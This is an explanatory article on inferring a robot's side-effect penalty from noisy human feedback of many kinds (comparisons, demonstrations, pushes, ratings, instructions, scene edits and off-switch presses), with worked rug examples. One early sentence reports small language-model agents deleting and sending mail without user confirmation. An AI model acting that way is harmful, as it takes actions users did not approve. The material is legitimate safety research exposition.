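# Learning a side-effect penalty from several kinds of human feedback, with a separate noise model for each

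## Side-effect penalties and noisy human choices

In AI safety, a side effect is an undesired change that a robot causes because its task reward, the score its designers gave it to maximize, doesn't account for that change. A robot rewarded for reaching the far side of a room will roll over a pale rug with muddy wheels if the rug lies on the shortest path. One remedy is for the robot to estimate a penalty for the side effect from what people demonstrate, prefer, correct or stop, and subtract it from the task reward. People make mistakes when they give this feedback, probably more with some kinds than with others, and the penalty the robot learns depends on how well it allows for those mistakes.

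In the usual example of a side effect, a robot breaks a vase. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and will probably knock over a vase of water in its way. A designer who foresees this can penalize broken vases, but the robot could also short out a socket or scrape the walls, and nobody can list every such accident in advance. Penalizing all change does not work well either, because a robot penalized for every difference from the room's starting state would also resist changes that other people make. One alternative the paper lists is to learn the penalty over many tasks and keep it separate from the task reward, because side effects resemble one another more than tasks do. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture.

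Software agents also have side effects. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) found in *Small agents should know what their tools do* that small open language models with access to a calendar and a mailbox delete things without the user's confirmation. On one set of test tasks, a model made 94 unconfirmed deletions and sends.

In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) learn the penalty directly from people. Their robot starts with a complete task reward and no knowledge of side effects. It asks a person for approvals, corrections or demonstrations, and sorts its actions into harmless, mildly harmful and severely harmful (breaking a vase is mild on carpet but severe on a hard floor). It then plans with a weighted combination of the task reward and the learned penalty. They assume that any feedback the person gives is accurate. The rest of the method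 below is designed to work without that assumption.

### The robot and the rug

Researchers usually describe the robot's world as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, such as the robot's position and the condition of the rug, and the robot takes an action. The world then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A reward function assigns a number to each step. A trajectory, written ξ, is a sequence of states and actions. A policy is a rule for picking actions. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) defines the return of a trajectory as the sum of its rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor. The example here is too short to need discounting, so "the reward of a trajectory" will mean the plain sum.

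A robot gets a reward of 4 for reaching a goal on the other side of a rug. It can drive straight across or take a detour, which subtracts c = 2 for time and battery. Crossing the rug also carries a penalty w that the task reward omits. The true value is w = 3, which the robot does not know.

| Trajectory | Task reward | Penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the rug | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Take the detour | 4 − 2 = 2 | 0 | 2 |

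On the task reward alone, the robot crosses the rug, because 4 is more than 2. With the penalty subtracted, the detour is better by w − c = 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, judge learned rewards by regret, which is the true reward a robot loses by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one. A robot that estimates the penalty at 1 crosses the rug and has a regret of 1. A robot that estimates it at 2.1 takes the detour and has no regret, although its estimate is poor. That estimate would lead to a regret of 0.5 in a room where the detour reduced the task reward by 2.5, because the robot would cross the rug.

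### A noisy choice

Now let a person who knows that the rug matters choose a path for the robot. A perfect chooser would always take the detour. Real people get distracted, misjudge distances or press the wrong key. The standard model makes the probability of each option proportional to the exponential of its reward:

P(option) = exp(β × reward of the option) / sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

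Researchers call such a choice noisy-rational, or Boltzmann-rational after the physicist whose distribution has the same form. The set of options in the sum is the choice set. The rationality level β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β goes to infinity the probability of picking the best option approaches 1.

For "detour or rug", the rewards are 4 − c and 4 − w. The 4 cancels, which leaves

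P(detour) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(w − c)))

With w = 3 and c = 2, this gives 0.50 at β = 0, 0.62 at β = 0.5 and 0.88 at β = 2.

Under this formula, serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. With β still at 0.5, if the rug is an heirloom with w = 12, the person takes the detour 99% of the time. If w is 2.2, which makes the two paths almost equally good, the person takes it 52% of the time. A model in which people slip at a fixed rate, whatever the stakes, would not capture this difference. The difference also makes noisy choices useful evidence, because how often the person takes the detour helps show how much worse crossing the rug is, not just that it is worse.

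### From the choice to the penalty

The robot sees the person's choice and uses Bayes' rule to infer w. It starts from a prior, its probabilities over possible penalties before any feedback. For each candidate penalty, it computes the likelihood, the probability that the person would have made this choice if that penalty were the true one. It multiplies each candidate's prior probability by its likelihood, then rescales the results to add up to 1. These new probabilities are the posterior.

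Suppose the robot considers only penalties of 1, 2 and 3, initially treats them as equally likely, and sees the person take the detour once.

| Candidate w | Prior | Likelihood of "detour" at β = 2 | Posterior at β = 2 | Posterior at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.41 |

The probability of w = 2 does not change, because that penalty makes the paths equally good and the person equally likely to choose either. The probabilities of the other two candidates change a lot if the robot assumes the person is reliable, which raises the average penalty from 2 to 2.51. If it assumes the person is unreliable, they change only a little, and the average rises to 2.16. With β = 0, the posterior would equal the prior. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) points out that as β goes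 to infinity, a choice becomes a hard constraint. The robot then discards every reward under which another option was better, which here rules out w = 1.

With three candidate rewards, the calculation takes only a line of arithmetic. Ghosal and colleagues ran it over 1,000 candidates in small grid worlds. Larger problems need approximations, such as the neural networks that Baur and colleagues train.

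The calculation needs a value for β, but choices between these two paths cannot determine it because only the product β(w − c) enters the formula. A person who takes the detour 62% of the time might have β = 0.5 and think the penalty is 3, or have β = 0.25 and think it is 4, and observing more of these choices will not distinguish the two cases. A robot that assumes the wrong β will therefore infer the wrong penalty even from good data.

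### Where the formula comes from

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the two-option version in 1952 as a model of paired comparisons. Each item has a positive score, and its probability of winning is its score divided by the sum of the two. Setting each score to exp(β × reward) gives the formula above. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the version for many options from an assumption about choice. Economists and psychologists adopted it, as did AI researchers who wanted to recover a reward from behavior. The earliest of these AI researchers had assumed that the person demonstrates the task perfectly.

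Jeon and colleagues offer a better argument for this model of people than its wide use. They start from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough, and assume that over many choices, the person's average reward falls short of the best available by a fixed amount ε. Many patterns of choice have the same ε, so they take the one with the highest entropy, which spreads the probabilities as evenly as the shortfall allows. They argue that any other pattern would assume something about the person that nobody has observed. By a classical result, the highest-entropy distribution with a fixed average reward is exponential, and β is whatever value produces the shortfall ε.

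With only two paths, the average reward alone fixes both probabilities, so maximizing entropy makes no difference. It does matter if the robot can also stay where it is, with rewards of 2 for the detour, 1 for the rug and 0 for staying. A person who falls short of the best reward by 0.5 on average might split evenly between the detour and the rug, or might choose the detour three times in four and staying otherwise. The highest-entropy pattern with that shortfall has probabilities of 0.616 for the detour, 0.268 for the rug and 0.116 for staying. Each drop of 1 in reward divides the probability by about 2.3, which corresponds to β = 0.83. A larger shortfall gives a lower β, which is 1.72 for a shortfall of 0.2 and 0 for a shortfall of 1, the amount random choice would produce here.

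A person's average shortfall determines β only once we know the options they were choosing from, which complicates carrying β from one situation to another. With the two original paths, an average shortfall of 0.5 is what a coin toss produces, so β is 0. With the third option in the set, the same shortfall means β = 0.83. The derivation also does not establish whether people really choose this way. Someone who crosses rugs out of habit has an average shortfall too, but their choices are not spread out evenly.

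A second justification derives the formula from axioms, as Luce's did. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, assumes that the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their values, whatever else is on offer, and that better options get higher probabilities. The first assumption is a form of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, so adding a third path must not change the odds of the detour against the rug. If ψ(d) is the odds between two options whose values differ by d, then the odds of detour against rug, times the odds of rug against staying, must equal the odds of detour against staying. So ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂), and the only increasing functions with that property are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(βd) with β above 0.

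The argument needs at least three options. With only two, any increasing curve satisfies the axiom, so for a choice between the detour and the rug, the formula is a natural convention that does not follow from the axiom. Pitis also proposes the axioms as a standard for how an artificial agent should choose, whereas Luce was trying to describe how people choose.

The independence assumption is known to describe people poorly when some options are near-duplicates. Suppose the robot could take ten detours that differ by a few centimeters. The formula treats them as ten separate options, so at β = 0.5 the probability that the person chooses a detour rises from 0.62 with one detour to 0.94 with ten, although the person faces the same decision. This hardly matters when a person compares two paths on a screen, but it matters more for demonstrations, where the choice set may contain every path the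 person could have steered, most of them nearly identical.

No axiom fixes β either. Doubling all the rewards and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so Pitis regards the idea of a right β as meaningless until the scale of the rewards is fixed. In the rug example, the known task reward sets this scale. The goal is worth 4 and the detour reduces the reward by 2, and these values determine the units of both w and β.

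### One β for every kind of feedback?

So far the person has made one kind of choice, but a robot in a home would get several kinds of feedback. Its owner might guide its arm through a movement, nudge it off course, answer a question about two paths or hit the off switch. Jeon and colleagues showed that each of these can be treated as a noisy-rational choice from some set of options, so the same formula covers them all. Their version of the formula allows a separate β for each piece of feedback. However, Ghosal and colleagues found that earlier work mostly left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used one value for every kind of feedback. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard methods for learning rewards, including those that train language models on people's preferences, still treat β as one fixed number for the overall noise.

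There is reason to expect some kinds of feedback to demand more of people than others. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, argue that a person who teaches a whole task has to attend to several things at once and will neglect some of them. For example, someone who shows a robot how to carry a knife through a kitchen may keep it well away from the stove but let it pass too close to people. They treat a choice between two movements as the low-effort alternative. A demanding demonstration could still be accurate, but a person who guides a robot's arm has to get the whole movement right, joint by joint, while a person who compares two movements only has to notice which is better, so a single β may not suit both.

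## Writing each kind of feedback as a choice

To give each kind of feedback its own β, the robot first needs a likelihood for each kind. Jeon and colleagues describe a procedure for writing one, which they call reward-rational implicit choice. First, list the options from which the person chose, including any that nobody showed them. Next, decide which robot behavior each option stands for. This step is the grounding, written ψ, and it is necessary because only robot behavior has a reward. Pressing an off button has no reward in itself, for example, but a robot standing still in the middle of the room does. Finally, put the rewards of those behaviors into the noisy-choice formula:

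P(option c) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / sum of exp(β × r(ψ(c′))) over all options c′

If an option could stand for several behaviors, the robot uses their average reward.

For a perfectly rational person, the likelihood again reduces to hard constraints, which require the behavior corresponding to the chosen option to have at least as high a reward as the behavior corresponding to every other option. We can use these inequalities to see quickly what a piece of feedback could reveal about the rug penalty w. With a finite β, the constraints become gradual, and penalties that slightly violate them stay plausible.

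### Comparisons

In a comparison, the person sees two paths and picks one. The choice set is those two paths, and each option refers to the path itself, so the likelihood is the "detour or rug" formula from the previous section. If someone who never makes mistakes picks the detour at c = 2, then w is at least 2. The choice doesn't set an upper limit on w, and it gives no information about the goal because both paths reach it.

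A longer detour can give the upper limit on w. With w = 3 and β = 2, the person picks a detour that lowers the reward by 2 with probability 0.88 and one that lowers it by 4 with probability 0.12. The most likely pair of answers therefore places w between 2 and 4. Halving this range with every further question would work if people never made mistakes, but a single wrong answer would make the robot permanently discard the half that contains w, which is a reason to keep the probabilities.

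### Demonstrations

A person who steers the robot across the room chooses among all the paths they could have steered, although nobody lists them. Each path again stands for itself. Suppose one path clips a corner of the rug. It loses 0.7 to time and battery use and does half the damage, so its true reward is 4 − 0.7 − 1.5 = 1.8, just below the detour's 2. If a person who chooses perfectly demonstrates the detour, they must also prefer it to clipping the corner, so w must be at least 2.6. The comparison only showed that w is at least 2.

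The extra option also makes the same person look less reliable. At β = 2, they pick the detour over the rug 88% of the time in a comparison but demonstrate the detour only 55% of the time, because clipping the corner is nearly as good.

Demonstrations can reveal more than w alone. Jeon and colleagues use a small grid world with a rug, where the robot knows neither w nor the value of the goal. Comparing two paths that both reach the goal gives no information about the goal's value, but a demonstration does, because the person could have steered somewhere else.

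The long list of options also makes demonstrations hard to compute with, because the formula divides by a sum over every option. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) use small grids in which a robot can move in eight directions for up to 35 steps. Even these grids allow about 4 × 10³¹ move sequences. Freedman and colleagues keep only the paths that are best under at least one candidate reward.

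*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) replaces the imaginary alternatives with paths the robot has taken. Its method treats a good demonstration as better than anything the robot does, and a demonstration of what to avoid as worse. In simulations with limited feedback, the method learned better than the usual approach of training on demonstrations first and adjusting with comparisons afterwards. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compares each demonstration with random behavior. In its tests, mostly of simulated walking and driving, this worked better than comparing the demonstration with other imperfect attempts.

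For a side-effect penalty, the comparison with random behavior could lose most of the information. A robot that wanders over the rug and never reaches the goal earns −w, and the detour beats that at any penalty above −2. The robot's own early attempts are a more useful comparison, because a robot that knows nothing about the penalty drives straight across the rug, which the person was avoiding. But once the robot takes the detour too, the method's assumption that the demonstration is better than the robot's behavior no longer holds.

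Choosing a whole path also assumes that the person can be sure of getting it. Ghosal and colleagues point out that nobody can select a path in advance in a world with chance events. They therefore model a demonstration as a series of choices, one action at a time, as does *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026). The likelihood is the product, over all the steps, of

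exp(β × Q(s, a)) / sum of exp(β × Q(s, b)) over all actions b

Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s, is the immediate reward plus the average value of the states that may follow. Ghosal and colleagues use "soft" Q-values, which assume that the person will keep choosing noisily.

To see the difference, suppose the person can steer the robot along the edge of the rug. This lowers the reward by 1, and with probability 0.3 the robot slips onto the rug and does the full damage of 3. The average reward is 4 − 1 − 0.3 × 3 = 2.1, slightly better than the detour. The person sensibly picks the edge, but this time the robot slips.

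A robot that models whole paths assumes the person chose "edge with a slip" over "edge without a slip" and "detour", and concludes that they hardly mind dirty rugs. With candidate penalties of 1, 2 and 3 and β = 2, its average estimate drops from 2 to 1.16. If it considers only the action the person chose, the estimate drops to 1.88. A small drop is reasonable, since someone who risks the edge probably doesn't think the penalty is enormous.

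### Pushes and improved paths

A person can also correct a robot by pushing it as it moves. The options are all the pushes they could have given. A push moves the robot at one moment, so the grounding has to fill in the rest of the path. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, bend the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push and keep both ends in place. They call the result the intended path, and its likelihood is proportional to

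exp(R(intended path) − λ × (distance between intended and planned path)²)

R is the total reward of a path. The other term represents the person's effort, which increases the further they move the robot from its plan. This formula omits β, as many others do.

The sum over all possible paths is again too large to compute, so Losey and colleagues approximate it around the planned path. The resulting update is fast enough to run while the person is still touching the robot. For each feature of the task, such as contact with the rug, the robot raises the feature's weight if the intended path has more of it than the planned path, and lowers the weight if it has less. In simulations, this did almost as well as a much slower full calculation. In a user study with a seven-jointed arm, people preferred a robot that learned from their pushes.

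Each push raises the estimated rug penalty by an amount that depends on how much contact the push avoided, not on the true penalty w. The person stops pushing once the robot goes around the rug by itself, so the estimate ends up a little above 2.6 whether the true w is 3 or 30. At 2.6, the detour becomes better than clipping the corner. The estimate is therefore high enough to keep the robot off the rug in this room, but not in one with a longer detour.

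A push often changes more than the person intended. Someone who pulls a robot arm closer to the table may also tilt the cup of coffee it is carrying, and the robot would then learn to tilt cups. Losey and colleagues suggest assuming that each push is meant to correct one feature, roughly the one that changed most, and updating only that feature's weight. This helps when the accidental change is small, but if the cup tilts a lot and the arm moves only a little, the robot will learn only to tilt cups.

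Sometimes the person gives the robot a better path instead of pushing it. Jeon and colleagues treat this as a comparison between the improved path and the robot's original one. The choice set is much smaller than for a push, which changes what the robot can conclude.

Suppose the robot is heading straight across the rug and a perfectly rational person moves it just far enough to clip the corner. If the robot treats this correction as an improvement, it learns only that clipping the corner beats crossing, so w is at least 1.4. If the robot treats the correction as a push and ignores effort, it also concludes that clipping the corner beats going all the way around. That would limit w to at most 2.6 and rule out the true value of 3.

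The person may have stopped early because pushing is tiring. If the effort is 0.3 for the small push and 0.8 for the full one, in the same units as the reward, the same push implies a penalty between 2 and 3.6. If the robot has no estimate of the effort, it is safer to treat the push as an improvement, although this gives no upper limit on the penalty.

### Approval and disapproval

A person with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button has only two options, but the grounding is less obvious. Jeon and colleagues let approval stand for the path that the robot took, and disapproval for the path that the person expected:

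P(approve) = exp(β × r(path taken)) / (exp(β × r(path taken)) + exp(β × r(path expected)))

The meaning of a thumbs-up then depends on which path the person expected. If a person who makes no errors expected the robot to cross the rug and approves when it takes the detour, w is at least 2. If they expected the detour, the robot's path is the same as the expected one, so approval has a probability of one half at any w and gives no information about w. If they expected the robot to cross the rug twice, they may approve of a single crossing even though they would have preferred none.

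*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people's approval depends on what the learner did before. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without walking on green ones. After every step, they rated the dog on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise and treats).

In the first two rounds, some participants saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green squares. Others saw an "alright" dog that avoided them by a roundabout route, or a good dog that took the shortest clean route. In the third round, everyone saw the alright dog. These are the ratings of its first step in that round:

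| Dog in the first two rounds | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

A robot that took these ratings at face value would conclude that some people like the roundabout route and others dislike it, although they all had the same instructions.

The experiment supports the general idea better than it supports Jeon and colleagues' exact formula. Participants who had already seen the alright dog twice saw it behave the same way again. If they had expected this, approval and disapproval should have been equally common, but their ratings were clearly negative. Perhaps they expected the dog to have learned something by then. In that case, the robot can't assume that people expect it to repeat what it did last time.

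MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback reflects how much better an action is than the learner's current behavior. Praise should then fade as the learner improves, and earlier studies found that trainers do give less feedback over time. A robot that mistakes fading praise for falling reward could unlearn the detour soon after learning it.

Timing adds more noise because people typically react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so a button press could refer to a decision 6 to 24 steps back.

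Simulated feedback can easily leave all this out. Metz and colleagues generate ratings from 1 to 10 by dividing the range of total rewards into ten equal bands. Before they add noise, a path gets the same rating whatever the simulated person saw earlier. Results from such simulated ratings probably make human ratings look more dependable than they are.

### Designers, instructions and clean rugs

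A designer who writes a reward function also chooses it from all the functions they might have written. Jeon and colleagues call the chosen function a proxy reward. Each possible function stands for the behavior it produces in the environments where the designer tested it. If none of the test rooms had a rug, a function with no rug penalty produces the same behavior as one with w = 3, so the robot can't conclude from the missing penalty that rugs don't matter.

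For spoken instructions, the choice set is everything the person might have asked for, and each instruction stands for all the paths that obey it. Suppose two paths avoid the rug, the usual detour with a reward of 2 and a longer one with a reward of 1. The reward for "avoid the rug" is their average, 1.5. If someone who always chooses the best instruction says this instead of "go straight across", w must be at least 2.5, although they may have had only the shorter detour in mind. Listing the alternatives lets the robot consider what the person did not say. For example, a robot that never moves obeys "do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stay still would have asked for that.

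Even the state of the room is evidence. The options are the states in which people could have left the room, and each stands for all the histories that could have led to it. If a rug in a busy room is spotless, people have probably been walking around it, which suggests that w is greater than the effort of walking around, at least for people. But the robot can't tell from the room's state whether someone cleaned the rug this morning.

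Some kinds of feedback don't fit the procedure neatly, and Jeon and colleagues had to modify the original methods slightly for three of them: approval, switching off, and the state of the room.

| Type | Choice set | Grounding | Likely sources of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two paths on offer | Each path stands for itself | Inattention, paths that look alike |
| Demonstration | All paths the person could steer, or all actions at each step | Each path or action stands for itself | Awkward controls, many joints to coordinate |
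| Correction | All pushes the person could give | The planned path, bent toward the push | Accidental changes, stopping early to save effort |
| Improved path | The improved path and the original | Each path stands for itself | Clumsy editing, differences too small to judge |
| Approval or disapproval | The two buttons | The path taken or the path expected | Changing expectations, late reactions |
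| Proxy reward | All reward functions the designer might have written | The behavior each produces in the test environments | Too few test environments, errors in the function |
| Instruction | All instructions the person might have given | The paths that obey each instruction | Vague wording, misunderstandings |
| State of the room | All states in which people could have left it | The histories that lead to each state | Cleaning, accidents, rooms that nobody uses |

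Some influences affect every row. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), a review of 141 papers, includes the person's knowledge, their tiredness and the interface's design among the conditions under which people give feedback. The noise in a demonstration may therefore depend on whether the person uses a joystick or moves the robot's arm by hand, and on whether it is their first demonstration of the day or their fiftieth.

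### Options the person did not have

In a comparison, the robot knows which options the person chose from because it showed them. With demonstrations, pushes and instructions, it has to guess what the options were, and a wrong guess can lead it to infer the opposite of what the person prefers. Freedman, Shah and Dragan give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs concludes that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

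The same can happen with the rug. Suppose a closed door blocks the detour, so the person must choose between driving the robot over the rug once and driving it over twice. They choose one crossing. With candidate penalties of 1, 2 and 3 and β = 2, the robot's average estimate rises slightly, from 2 to 2.04, if its model accounts for the closed door. If the model wrongly includes the detour as an option, the estimate falls to 1.52. If it also omits the option of crossing twice, leaving only one crossing and the detour, the estimate falls to 1.49. With either of these lower estimates, the robot will drive over the rug when the door is open again.

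Freedman and colleagues used simulations to measure the effect of assuming the wrong choice set. A robot had to reach a goal in a grid containing lava, and it learned from a simulated person who demonstrated the best path available to them. The researchers measured regret relative to a robot that knew the right choice set, so negative regret means that the mistake happened to help. "Best option" here means the best of all the options that the person had or that the robot thought they had.

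| Did the person have the best option? | The robot's assumed choice set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some options missing, others added | −0.001 |
| No | Too large | 0.228 |
| No | Some options missing, others added | 2.059 |

The median regret was 0 in every row, so a wrong choice set often made no difference to what the robot did. The large average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7. These happen when the person's choice looks like the worst option in the robot's set. In one example, the person could only demonstrate long paths through a lot of lava and picked the least bad one. The robot compared it only with shorter, safer paths and concluded that the person wanted long journeys and as much lava as possible.

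Smaller errors can matter too. In another test, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed they had also considered paths that avoided both the goal and the lava. This mismatch alone led to a regret of 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should assume a large choice set, because it is less likely to leave out options the person had. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend a small one. They consider people who control an assistive robot arm with a joystick and can't keep a cup of coffee upright. If someone can't avoid spilling three quarters of the coffee, a robot that assumes they could have spilled any amount will conclude that they wanted to spill it.

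They prove that with a perfectly rational person, too large a choice set can make the robot certain of the wrong reward. With too small a set, at worst it learns nothing. Their robot compares a demonstration only with noisier or simpler versions of it, which the person could surely have produced. In a study with ten students, who taught a robot arm three tasks they could not demonstrate properly, this method led to more accurate rewards and lower regret than assuming any demonstration was possible.

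These recommendations can be reconciled. In Freedman and colleagues' results, assuming too many options did harm on average only if they included something better than anything the person could do. The joystick user is in that position, so assuming too few options is the safer mistake there. It stays safe only if the person really had the options the robot assumes, and noisier or simpler versions of their own demonstration meet that condition. The first three rows of the table differ too little to support either side, since each average covers just 24 widely varying cases.

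Freedman and colleagues found that robots with too large a choice set tended to be less confident than they should be, but Jonnavittula and Losey found them overconfident, both in their proof and in simulations with noisy people. It isn't clear why the results differ. Either way, in the rug example, the robot should include the detour only if it has reason to think that the person could have steered that route.

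### Moving the rug instead of the robot

Jeon and colleagues also intended their procedure for kinds of feedback that nobody had invented yet. The method in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) is a good test of this. In a virtual version of the scene, the robot repeats the same motion while the person rearranges the objects around it until the motion is acceptable. In the rug example, the person would pull the rug out of the way.

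The procedure also works when a person gives feedback by rearranging the room. The options are all the ways the person could have arranged it, including leaving it alone. Each arrangement is mapped to the robot's fixed motion through it, and this motion has a reward because the state of the world includes the rug's position. The likelihood of an edit is proportional to exp(β × (reward of the motion in the new arrangement − effort of the edit)).

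A perfectly rational person who pulls the rug away shows that w is at least the effort of moving it. This inequality doesn't include the detour, so if the effort is 0.5, the robot learns that w is at least 0.5 but still doesn't know whether to drive around the next rug. Ngui and colleagues suggest that edits that stop exactly where the motion becomes acceptable could reveal how much a preference is worth, but they have not tried this yet.

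Edits to the scene show more clearly than corrections to the robot's motion which object matters. When someone pushes a robot arm away from a laptop, the push also changes the arm's posture, the length of its path and its distance from the edge of the table, and any of these could be the reason for the push. In one test, a laptop stood next to a cup and the robot had to avoid only the laptop. None of the four models tested could learn this from corrections, and all of them predicted high penalties around the original positions of both objects. From edits that moved the laptop away, one model learned roughly the right penalty, two learned to avoid too wide an area, and the fourth, an older method, failed to connect the penalty to the laptop.

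Ngui and colleagues argue that only the object that moved can explain an edit, since the robot's motion stays the same. That rules out the motion as an explanation, but moving a laptop also changes its distance from the cup, so the edit could still be about either the robot or the cup. They also made all the edits themselves, so we can't tell how noisy this kind of feedback is, or what β would suit it, until ordinary people try it.

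## What switching a robot off says about the penalty

A person who has no time to push the robot or move the rug can still switch the robot off. The robot can learn about the penalty from this, because the person chose not to let it continue. Researchers have proposed three likelihoods for a press of the off switch, and what the robot infers about the penalty depends on which one it uses.

### Off or continue

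Jeon and colleagues give the person two options, pressing the off switch or doing nothing. Doing nothing stands for the path the robot was going to take. Pressing the switch stands for the path so far, followed by the robot standing still for the rest of the available time.

Suppose the robot is about to drive onto the rug. Standing still has a reward of 0, because the rug stays clean but the robot never reaches the goal. Crossing has a reward of 4 − w, so

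P(off) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(4 − w)))

The detour does not appear in this formula. If the person never makes mistakes, a press means that w is at least 4, the value of the goal, whereas choosing the detour in a comparison only showed that w was at least 2. With the true penalty of 3, such a person would pick the detour if asked but would not press the switch, because crossing earns 1 and standing still earns 0.

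Real people sometimes press anyway. With w = 3, the probability of a press is 0.38 at β = 0.5, 0.12 at β = 2 and 0.007 at β = 5. A robot that assumes β = 5 therefore expects a press hardly ever to happen unless w is 4 or more. Suppose it considers penalties of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 equally likely, and the person panics and presses the switch once.

| | Probability of w = 3 | Probability of w = 5 | Average penalty |
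|---|---|---|---|
| Before the press | 0.20 | 0.20 | 3 |
| After it, assuming β = 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 3.57 |
| After it, assuming β = 5 | 0.004 | 0.66 | 4.66 |

If someone later blocks the detour, a robot with an estimate of 3.57 will still correctly cross the rug. With an estimate of 4.66, it will stay where it is and have a regret of 1.

The threshold of 4 also depends on the grounding. Someone who stops the robot may intend to restart it and steer it around the rug. If their effort reduces the value by 0.5 and the detour reduces it by 2, pressing the switch is worth 1.5 to them, and a rational press implies only that w is at least 2.5. A press also carries different information if the person could have corrected the robot's path instead.

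### The moment of the press

Suppose the robot is halfway across when the person presses, and has done half the damage. Standing still now has a reward of −w/2 and continuing has a reward of 4 − w. The damage already done counts against both options, so it cancels out, and a press is now rational only if w is at least 8. Once the robot has left the rug, no penalty makes a press rational. This is a problem because people react late. Someone who meant to stop the robot at the edge of the rug may press when it is already in the middle, and the robot will then infer a larger penalty than if they had pressed in time.

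Ghosal and colleagues assume instead that the person sees the robot's whole plan in advance and picks the point where it should end. The choice set contains every stopping time, including the end of the plan:

P(stop at t) = exp(β × reward up to t) / sum of exp(β × reward up to k) over all times k

For the rug, consider four end points: before the rug (0), halfway across (−w/2), the far edge (−w) and the goal (4 − w). With w = 3 and β = 0.5, the person chooses them with probabilities 0.30, 0.14, 0.07 and 0.49. A perfectly rational person never stops the robot halfway, since stopping it before the rug would have been better. The robot therefore has to explain a halfway stop as a slip, and it learns less from it. Starting from an average of 3, as before, its estimates are:

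| | Off or continue, β = 0.5 | Off or continue, β = 5 | Stopping times, β = 0.5 | Stopping times, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop before the rug | 3.57 | 4.66 | 3.58 | 4.66 |
| Stop halfway | 3.38 | 4.91 | 3.12 | 3.98 |

The two models give the same result for an early press but different results for a late one. The first suits someone who had no chance to stop the robot before walking in and finding it on the rug, while the second suits someone who watches the plan on a screen before the robot moves.

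### Running out of patience

Baur and colleagues model a supervisor who stops the robot once it has performed badly enough. For each action, they calculate the shortfall, which is the value of the best available action minus the value of the action taken. The shortfalls add up over time, and a factor ρ between 0 and 1 shrinks the older ones at every step. The hazard, the probability that the person stops the robot at this step if they have not done so already, is

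hazard = 1 − exp(−λ × accumulated shortfall)

A higher λ means a less forgiving person. The likelihood that the person switches the robot off at a given step is the hazard at that step times the probability that they did not switch it off at any earlier step.

In this model, a robot that turns toward the rug instead of taking the detour has a shortfall of w − 2 if w is above 2, and 0 otherwise. With w = 3 and λ = 0.5, the person stops it immediately with probability 0.39. If the person doesn't, and the robot makes no further mistakes, the probability of a stop at each later step depends on ρ. With ρ = 0.1, the value in Baur and colleagues' simulations, it drops to 0.05 at the next step. With ρ = 1 it stays at 0.39, and only 8% of people would let five steps pass without stopping the robot. A ρ above 0 thus allows for people who react late.

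However, the model does not allow for accidental presses. If the robot has done nothing wrong, the accumulated shortfall is 0 and so is the hazard. If the true penalty were 1, crossing the rug would be the right choice, so a single accidental press would permanently rule out the true penalty, however low λ is. Adding a small constant to the hazard would prevent this.

The table shows what a perfectly rational person's behavior implies under the first two models. For the third, it assumes a person who tolerates no shortfall.

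| Likelihood | The person compares the plan with | Stop before the rug | No stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off or continue | Standing still | w is at least 4 | w is at most 4 |
| Stopping times | Every earlier end to the plan | w is at least 4 | w is at most 4 |
| Rising hazard | The best action available | w is above 2 | w is at most 2 |

The right likelihood depends on what people use the switch for. If they use it as an emergency stop, it makes sense to compare the robot's behavior with standing still. The third model is a closer fit for a trainer who stops the robot whenever it could do better. If the robot mistakes a trainer's press for an emergency stop, it will set the threshold at 4 instead of 2.

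### When nobody presses

All three models also treat the absence of a stop as evidence. Baur and colleagues call such an observation right-censored, a term from survival analysis, because the data show only that the person had not stopped the robot by the time the recording ended. Its likelihood is the probability that the person lets every step pass.

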